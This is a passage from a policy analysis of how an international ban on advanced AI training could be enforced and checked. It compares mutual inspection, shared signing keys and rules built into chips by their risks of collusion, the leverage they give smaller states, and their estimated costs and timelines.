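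Whether verification or automatic locks suit a ban better depends on how long a breakout must last to be decisive. Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which they expected models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin for better methods. Early in a ban, therefore, one forbidden run would probably not give anyone a decisive lead. A cheater would need a series of larger runs, which would give the others time to notice and respond, so verification would suit this period better. As secret research used up the margin, a single run would become more dangerous and automatic locks would become more useful.

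A cheater would also struggle to profit openly. Aarne and Petrie note that releasing a secretly trained model would reveal that somebody had trained it, and suggest that countries might be satisfied with checking the models that developers make public. Checking only those models would be too lax for a ban, since an army or intelligence agency could use its model without releasing it.

### Spreading chip production

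If governments spread chip production as Aarne and Petrie suggest, so that no state or bloc could make AI chips independently, a state that wanted to leave a hardware agreement would first have to build the factories and machines it lacked, and the others could watch it do so.

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher version of this, in which governments would dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to build what a breakout requires. They decided against it so that people could keep using current AI. Their draft instead calls for gathering chips into a limited number of monitored sites, which are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable.

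Distributing production would do little to stop a state from using chips it already had. It would also delay a large breakout more than a small one. Chips a tenth as fast as H100s are easier to make, and if the connections between them were good enough, 10,000 of them could finish a forbidden run in the same 12 days as 1,000 H100s.

The present division of the industry also favors the United States. Its partners the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply much of what it lacks, so an American-led bloc would be much closer to independence than China. Real dispersal would require an essential step to happen in countries that neither power could easily pressure, but both powers are spending heavily to bring production home.

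### How enforcers could collude

Mutual inspection relies on each enforcer wanting to catch the other. If the United States and China decided they would both gain from an exemption, their inspectors could stop looking in certain places, and their keyholders could sign whatever the exemption required.

A joint exemption for a lab run by the enforcers alone would leave every other country facing two powers with AI that nobody else was allowed to build. The exemption might still look responsible. Goldstein and Salib, who argue that racing for AI supremacy is misguided, propose that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI lab, and Aarne and Petrie list a shared international project among the ways to preserve a balance of power. Such a project could reduce the danger of war between the two countries.

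The incentives in the stability model also change when the two sides cooperate. Neither has to fear that the other will win, and without a race they might think a catastrophe less likely. If each valued shared dominance at 1.2 and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, a joint breakout would be worth 1.08 to each, more than the ban. The risk would have to exceed about 17 percent to deter them.

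Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft, describes the proposed agreement as a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who formed such coalitions against an urgent common threat. Those examples give some reason to think the two powers might sign. But coalition partners may be reluctant to accuse each other, especially in front of smaller states.

Colluding enforcers would each worry that the other was using the shared exemption as cover for a separate project, so they would still need some way to check on each other. Many more people would also have to keep the secret.

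### Inspectors and keyholders from other states

Parties outside the Executive Council have very little power under the MIRI draft. The council may invite parties of its choosing to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote. The United States and China conduct the interviews with AI researchers. Council members fund the technical body's regular budget and can dismiss its head. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but it cannot overrule the council.

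A stronger arrangement would permanently station inspectors from other countries at American and Chinese sites. Argentina and Brazil accepted a similar outside check when they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect them alongside their joint agency. The organizers could choose the inspectors' nationalities by lot so that the host could not pick friendly ones. A group of parties would also need the right to demand a challenge inspection without the council's consent. Under the draft, the inspected country must also approve the inspectors.

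For shared keys, the quorum should be too large for the two leading powers and their dependents to reach alone. Among the candidates to hold the other keys, states with strong AI industries would understand the requests best, but they might want to join the exemption. States with no prospect of building advanced AI would gain less from an exemption, but they would find it harder to judge technical evidence or resist pressure. A joint key for the smaller states would help only if the bloc made its decisions by a vote that one patron could not easily buy.

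The signing body without military ties in Buterin's proposal would have less reason to accept an exemption for armed forces. But with device-independent signatures, it could not refuse permission to a single secret military site. It would be more useful if it approved rule changes, because it could then block an update that exempted military chips. To be independent, it would need its own funding, staff appointed by neither power, and a key stored outside both countries.

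Aarne and Petrie mention that large multinational companies might also have enough influence to negotiate a vote. Companies would add technical knowledge, but the biggest AI and chip firms answer to the governments that their vote would be meant to restrain.

### Publishing results and protecting whistleblowers

Outsiders can act on a violation only if they learn about it. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body share detailed information with the parties or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. But either council member can veto the body's decisions, so two colluding powers could prevent disclosure or replace an official who insisted on it.

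Automatic publication would be harder to suppress. The agreement could require inspectors to release the date and verdict of every visit, the number of registered chips in each country, and the names of the keyholders who signed each license. Other governments could compare the totals with chip sales and satellite images. Exact locations would have to stay confidential, because a public list would help anyone who wanted to attack the sites. False reports that both powers had agreed on would still be published, so publication would work best alongside outside inspectors.

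A whistleblower could expose what inspectors had agreed to ignore. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to protect anyone who reports violations in good faith, including contractors and officials, and their families. Parties could not fire, prosecute or threaten them, and secrecy contracts could not bar them from reporting. Parties would also offer them asylum and safe travel. A 1949 American law allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to settle in the country with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

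Suppose everyone who knows about a secret project has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The table shows the chance that at least one person does.

| People who know | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 50 | 64% | 95% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.8% |

If two enforcers each needed 50 people, their joint project would be much more likely to leak than a breakout by one of them. A project with ten carefully chosen people would have a fair chance of staying secret for years, and research into more efficient training may not need many more people than that. Leaks would be less likely where a government watched the researchers closely or punished their relatives.

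Whistleblower protections would also be weakest against the council members. Under the draft, mistreating a whistleblower violates the agreement, but an accused council member could apparently block a finding against it with its own vote. A whistleblower who exposed both powers at once would need a third country willing to shelter them. Scher and colleagues consider financial rewards for whistleblowers but worry that governments would see these as paying citizens to betray their own country.

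### What leverage weaker states would have

Outside inspectors and keyholders can restrain the great powers only if ignoring them has consequences. Countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment or materials have some leverage, because they could stop deliveries and repairs. This would limit future production but would not switch off the chips already in use.

Hosting AI infrastructure would give a smaller state more immediate power. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could move important AI infrastructure into third countries, where the host could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A host could do the same if it learned that the great powers were violating the agreement together. But neither great power is likely to put its military computers abroad, and either might invade or threaten a host that tried to seize its equipment.

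Weaker states could also refuse to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the two powers would need the rest of the world to comply. Leaving would be dangerous for a single small state, because the draft denies advanced chips to outsiders and allows force against a state that works toward superintelligence. If dozens of countries threatened to leave together, the powers would find it harder to punish them.

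Aarne and Petrie observe that states falling behind in AI have more influence early, while their military and economic strength still counts. The same reasoning suggests that smaller states should bargain before the ban begins, demanding keys and inspection rights before they register their chips and accept foreign control. They would also need a say over amendments, because two council members who could amend the agreement by themselves could later take those rights away.

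### Extortion by veto

Any state that can block an exemption by withholding its signature may also be able to block something that others need. Suppose all AI chips stop unless all five keyholders renew the rules. One of them could demand a loan, a trade concession or the end of sanctions in return for its signature. The state with the fewest chips would have the strongest bargaining position, because it would lose the least from a stoppage. If losses were proportional to the number of chips, a country with a million would lose twenty times as much as a keyholder with 50,000.

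The threat is more serious if the extortionist has secretly escaped its own locks, since a stoppage would then hurt only its rivals. Governments that feared this would be tempted to keep a secret reserve of unrestricted chips as insurance, and those chips could also run forbidden training.

The most direct response is to require fewer keyholders to renew existing rules than to change them, although this creates a risk of secret extensions. Limiting the veto to AI research, with a guaranteed minimum for chips that serve hospitals and banks, would suit an AI ban better than it would suit a looser agreement, because a ban would already forbid most advanced research and leave an extortionist less lawful work to threaten.

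Aarne and Petrie consider keeping the veto on purpose. Advanced AI could affect everyone, so its development should arguably need the consent of every major party. A lagging state might use its veto to make a leader slow down, share technology or take more precautions. They compare this to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Withholding a signature would be a less violent version of the same threat. A demand for more safety or a fairer share of the benefits could be hard to distinguish from extortion, but keyholders could at least be required to publish their reasons for refusing.

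The parties to a ban could require every party's signature to loosen the rules but only a few signatures to keep them as they are. Then two colluding enforcers could not legally exempt themselves, and a single extortionist could not stop everyone's chips by withholding its signature. Tightening the rules would still be difficult. If it took every signature, one state could demand payment for accepting a lower limit that the others urgently needed. If it took only a few, those few could impose limits that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

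## What each option would cost

An AI ban would be expensive whoever enforced it, because it would stop developers from training the models they most want to build. The cost of checking the enforcers is only what the checks add, such as inspectors, extra hardware, delays and idle chips. The Congressional Budget Office (1990) made a similar distinction in *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties*. It counted the expense of cutting the missile tubes out of old American submarines, which a treaty would require, but not the expense of retiring the submarines, which the navy would soon have done anyway.

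The value of the world's AI chips gives a yardstick for these costs. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, or $31,250 each, the 20.2 million advanced chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would be worth

20.2 million × $31,250 ≈ $631 billion.

This is only an illustration, since the chips differ in age, speed and price. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. If owners replaced the whole stock every five years, they would spend about $126 billion a year, or $346 million a day. Actual spending on AI data centers must be higher, because it also covers buildings, power and expansion.

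### What arms inspections have cost

Visiting inspectors are cheap. The 2012 US defense budget included a little over $8 million for the teams that inspected Russian bases under New START and escorted Russian inspectors at American ones, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation*. If both countries used their full quotas of 18 inspections, the United States paid about $444,000 for each pair of visits, one made and one hosted. The Heritage Foundation thought the $8 million was probably a small part of the Pentagon's total cost. The Pentagon expected to spend $301 million carrying out the treaty from 2014 to 2018, or about $60 million a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Sets Numbers for New START*, but the Department of Defense (2014) plan for those years covered weapons cuts as well as verification.

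Permanent inspectors cost far more. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office expected the first START treaty to cost the United States $100 million to $390 million a year, more than half of it to pay for round-the-clock monitoring at four or five factories in each country. Consumer prices are now roughly two and a half times as high, so that range would be about $250 million to $1 billion in today's dollars.

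Hosting inspectors can cost more than sending them. Under the INF Treaty, the United States spent $45 million to $50 million (in 1990 dollars) to set up its monitoring post at Votkinsk, but $105 million to $110 million to prepare for the Soviet post at Magna, Utah. Most of the money at Magna reportedly went to protecting nearby communications from Soviet eavesdropping. A country that hosted inspectors at a data center full of secrets would face similar costs. Protecting 200 data centers as heavily as Magna would cost about $50 billion in today's money.

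Open Skies had a small budget, but it was easy to cut. The two American aircraft were so old that they completed only 65 percent of their missions between 2007 and 2017, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Arms Control Implementation* (2019). The Air Force planned to spend $189.7 million to develop two replacements and another $125 million on procurement. A House committee had already removed more than $222 million for new aircraft in 2018 and wanted to forbid the purchase until Russia complied with the treaty, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Lawmakers Want to Axe Funding for New Surveillance Planes*. The Air Force then planned to ask for $76 million for 2021, but its final request included none of that money, according to the Arms Control Association. After the United States left the treaty, the Air Force decided to scrap both old planes. It had just spent $41.5 million replacing their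 film cameras with digital sensors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard*. An enforcer of an AI ban could weaken inspection in the same way, by underfunding its share without openly refusing to take part.

Arms control has usually looked likely to save more money than it costs. The Congressional Budget Office expected the agreements it studied in 1990 to save at least $9 billion a year, while inspections and compliance would cost no more than about $0.7 billion a year once they were running. In 2020 it estimated that the end of New START could cost the Pentagon as much as $439 billion for more weapons, plus $28 billion a year to maintain them, according to Defense News' *CBO US nuclear weapons budget could skyrocket if Russia treaty ends* (2020). The end of the treaty could also add no cost if the United States kept to its existing plans,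 and the Congressional Budget Office (2020) found that the same was true of a modest increase, to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. An AI ban might likewise save money that countries would otherwise spend racing each other, but nobody can say how much.

### Inspectors for 200 data centers

Suppose that the world's AI chips were in 200 declared sites, with about 100,000 chips in each. Suppose also that an inspector works 200 eight-hour days a year, and that the host provides one escort for each inspector. The Congressional Budget Office counted $500 a day for a private contractor in 1990, which is about $1,250 today, or $250,000 for a working year. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all hours would take

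2 × 8,760 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 11 inspectors per site.

That makes 2,200 inspectors and 2,200 escorts, at a cost of about $1.1 billion a year. The table compares this with three other arrangements.

| Arrangement at 200 sites | Inspectors employed | Cost per year, including hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 155 one-week visits by teams of ten | 110 | $0.1 billion |
| Two resident inspectors per site, working days only | 400 | $0.2 billion |
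| Two inspectors on duty at all hours | 2,200 | $1.1 billion |
| Teams of 30, as at Votkinsk | 12,000 | $15 billion to $25 billion |

With 155 visits a year, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of visiting at least one of two violating sites. The cost estimate for these visits starts from the New START cost of $444,000 for each visit made and hosted, adjusts it for inflation, and doubles the inspectors' time to allow for travel, preparation and rest. The second arrangement copies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The estimate for the largest teams assumes that both countries would pay what the United States paid under the INF Treaty, which was $10 million to $20 million a year at Votkinsk and $20 million to $30 million a year for hosting at Magna.

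Two inspectors on duty at all hours would cost less than 1 percent of the $126 billion a year owners would spend replacing chips, and teams as large as those at Votkinsk would cost 12 to 20 percent. The choice would depend on how much of the work inspectors could leave to cameras, seals and network taps. Taps on the lines connecting a site to the outside world would add little, since Cankaya put them at less than 0.01 percent of the price of a data center. Taps between the chips, at 0.2 to 1.5 percent, would cost $1.3 billion to $9.5 billion if that percentage applied to the value of the chips alone.

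The cost of inspection depends as much on the number of sites as on the size of the teams. If the same chips were spread over 2,020 sites of 10,000 chips each, keeping two inspectors at each site at all hours would cost about $11 billion a year instead of $1.1 billion. The MIRI draft therefore bars parties from spreading their chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor, and lets the technical body order them to consolidate. Large data centers could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely, which would shift part of the cost from inspectors to small owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the compute needed for a violation falls, because more people will be able to commit one.

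Inspections can also interrupt a site's work. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of this disruption at $100,000 to $5 million for a factory, in 1990 dollars, including compensation to private owners for lost output.

### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

The largest cost of inspection could come from idle chips. Under the MIRI draft, if the technical body decides its methods cannot show what some hardware is doing, the owner must power it off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the fallback that makes monitoring dependable. When the chips are all in one building, the operator can cut their power from a single point.

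If a tenth of the world's chips were off for a year, about $12.6 billion worth of hardware would go to waste. Owners would save about $1.4 billion on electricity, assuming one kilowatt per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost could be much higher in the early years of a ban. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states would need about five years of serious work before they could verify rules about what data centers compute. If half of all chips had to stay off for those five years, the wasted hardware would be worth about $316 billion.

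A better verification tool that kept 1 percent of the chips running for a year would save about $1.26 billion, more than the yearly cost of having two inspectors on duty at all 200 sites.

A rule that switches off unverifiable chips would also affect the parties unequally. The technical body decides, but the United States and China can each veto its decision. Either could therefore keep its own unverifiable chips running, while a third country would have to switch its chips off unless one of the two objected. The rule also gives owners a reason to hide chips instead of declaring them. Governments could offer to buy untraced chips, and a million of them would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price.

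### Extra hardware in every chip

Nobody has built a guarantee processor for an AI chip, so any price for one is a guess. Aarne and Petrie use 5 percent of the chip's cost as an example, and suppose this would rise to 10 percent if two rival blocs each supplied their own version of the security parts. They think the increase would not make the idea unworkable. Their percentages give these figures for the whole stock of 20.2 million chips.

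| | 5 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per chip | $1,560 | $3,125 |
| Extra cost for the whole stock | $32 billion | $63 billion |
| Extra cost per year, over five years | $6.3 billion | $12.6 billion |

Even the lower figure is several times the cost of two inspectors on duty at all hours. The hardware would not replace all the inspectors, but it could enforce a limit between visits and might allow many chips to run that would otherwise have to stay off. On these assumptions, it would pay for itself if it kept more than 5 percent of the chips in use.

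A guarantee processor might also slow the chip, but engineers do not yet know by how much. A 5 percent slowdown would be equivalent to switching off about a million chips and would cost the owners another $6.3 billion a year in wasted hardware.

Petrie's off-switch circuits would probably be cheaper, because they would take up less than 1 percent of the area of an H100, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If the price of each chip rose by a full 1 percent, the whole stock would cost an extra $6.3 billion, spread over several years. Adapting the counters in existing chips would cost the least, but chip owners could tamper with them most easily.

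### Keys that cost little until they stop something

Running a shared-key system would take few people. Suppose five keyholders each keep four staff on duty at all hours to review requests and guard the signing machines. Each keyholder would need 22 people, so all five together would need 110 and pay them about $28 million a year. Buildings and equipment would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

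A halt would be much more expensive. Stopping all AI chips for a week would waste about $2.4 billion of their working life. This is a minimum, because it leaves out what hospitals, banks and other customers would lose without the service, which could be far more.

Mistakes alone could make this a regular expense. Suppose that the keyholders face ten disputed decisions a year and that each wrongful refusal stops every chip for a week. If each of the five has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing to sign, the average yearly loss would be

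- $0.2 billion if any three of the five must sign
- $9.9 billion if all five must sign

Under Buterin's scheme, if each of the three signing bodies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week and each stoppage lasted a week, the average loss would be about $380 million a year.

A political dispute could last much longer than a mistake. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and had not returned when the treaty expired three years later. If keyholders had withheld their signatures from all chips for that long, about $379 billion of hardware would have stood idle, or 60 percent of the stock. Governments would not tolerate this, and most would look for a way around the locks long before the three years were up. A keyholder with few chips of its own could also use the threat of a halt for extortion.

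A deliberate pause could cost nearly as much for each year it lasted. The 90 to 99 percent cut that Buterin wants to be able to make in an emergency would waste $114 billion to $125 billion worth of chips in a year. Governments that saw signs of approaching catastrophe might think this cheap, but they would be less willing to pay it for a false alarm.

### How long each option would take

Inspection could begin soonest. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies already know where most large AI data centers are and that governments could locate the rest within days or weeks. Their draft allows 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site, but they concede that moving the chips could take longer if the sites had to expand. They also describe a staged schedule, with 10 days for data centers of more than 100,000 H100s and another 30 days for those of more than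 10,000.

The INF Treaty shows that governments can inspect many places quickly once they have agreed on the rules. American teams had 60 days to visit all 133 bases the Soviet Union had declared. They only had to count missiles and look for banned equipment, while the first visits to data centers would also involve installing cameras, seals and taps. Harack and colleagues thought the network devices might take as little as several months.

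Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing chip controls that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state, though less secure versions might take only months. Governments would then have to either wait for new chips with the controls to spread, which could take another four years, or refit the old ones. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that refitting would take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Ansari cites a slower schedule, in which development and adoption would together take five and a half to eight years.

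Shared keys would face the same delay, because chips need locks before anyone can license them. A license check in the firmware of existing chips would be faster to introduce but easier to defeat. A ban that started soon would therefore have to rely on inspection at first. The methods for checking what chips compute would be least mature then, and the pressure to switch off chips whose use was in doubt would be greatest.

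### Who would pay

In past treaties, the inspecting country usually paid for its own staff and their international travel, and the host paid for escorts, meals, lodging and travel inside its borders. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency both sends American inspectors abroad and escorts foreign inspectors at home. If the parties to an AI ban followed this custom, the United States and China would pay most of the cost, because they would have the most sites to open to inspectors and the strongest reason to inspect each other.

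Under the MIRI draft, members of the Executive Council also pay the technical body's regular budget. This spares smaller countries the expense but lets the two states that most need monitoring set the budget for it. A levy on new chips would be harder for one government to withhold if the chipmakers paid it directly to the technical body. A 1 percent levy on $126 billion in annual chip sales would raise about $1.26 billion, enough to keep two inspectors on duty at all hours at 200 sites. The rate would have to be higher if a ban reduced chip sales. Inspectors from countries outside the council would also need a guaranteed share of the money, or the council could exclude them by refusing to fund their travel.

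Chip buyers would pay for guarantee processors through higher prices, so the countries with the most new chips would pay the most. Companies would bear much of the cost of a halt or a power-off order unless governments compensated them. The U.S. Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The MIRI draft leaves the chips in private ownership, so companies and governments would probably argue in court over whether an order to idle a data center amounts to taking it.

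### Costs without a price

Some of the heaviest burdens would not be financial. American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses already work under continuous inspection, but by their own government. Foreign inspectors in a data center could see trade secrets or private data, and the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches might sometimes let a company keep them out. The Congressional Budget Office foresaw this problem with surprise inspections in 1990, and expected that a country that refused one would have to satisfy the inspectors in some other way, such as releasing detailed records. Researchers would also lose some privacy, because the MIRI draft relies partly on interviewing them to find banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

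Shared keys and rules built into chips would expose fewer secrets than inspections, but they would take more control away from governments. A country can expel foreign inspectors and keep its data centers running, but if its chips needed foreign signatures, it could lose the computing power its economy depended on. Later governments would inherit that dependence on foreign signatures.

The table compares the three options, using the illustrative figures for 200 sites and 20.2 million chips.

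| | Mutual inspection | Shared keys | Rules in every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $1 billion a year for two inspectors at all hours | Tens of millions a year to run | 5 to 10 percent on the price of chips |
| Lost computing capacity | Any chips that inspectors cannot verify | All licensed chips during a halt | An unmeasured loss of speed |
| Time to build | Months to start, about five years to mature | Five and a half to eight years | Five and a half to eight years |
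| Secrecy | Foreigners inside sensitive sites | Evidence of chip use for the keyholders | Little exposure if the design is sound |
| Sovereignty | Foreign officials on home soil | Foreign power to stop the chips | Foreign say over what chips may do |
| Worst failure | A secret site that nobody visits | A worldwide shutdown | A hidden backdoor that frees one side |
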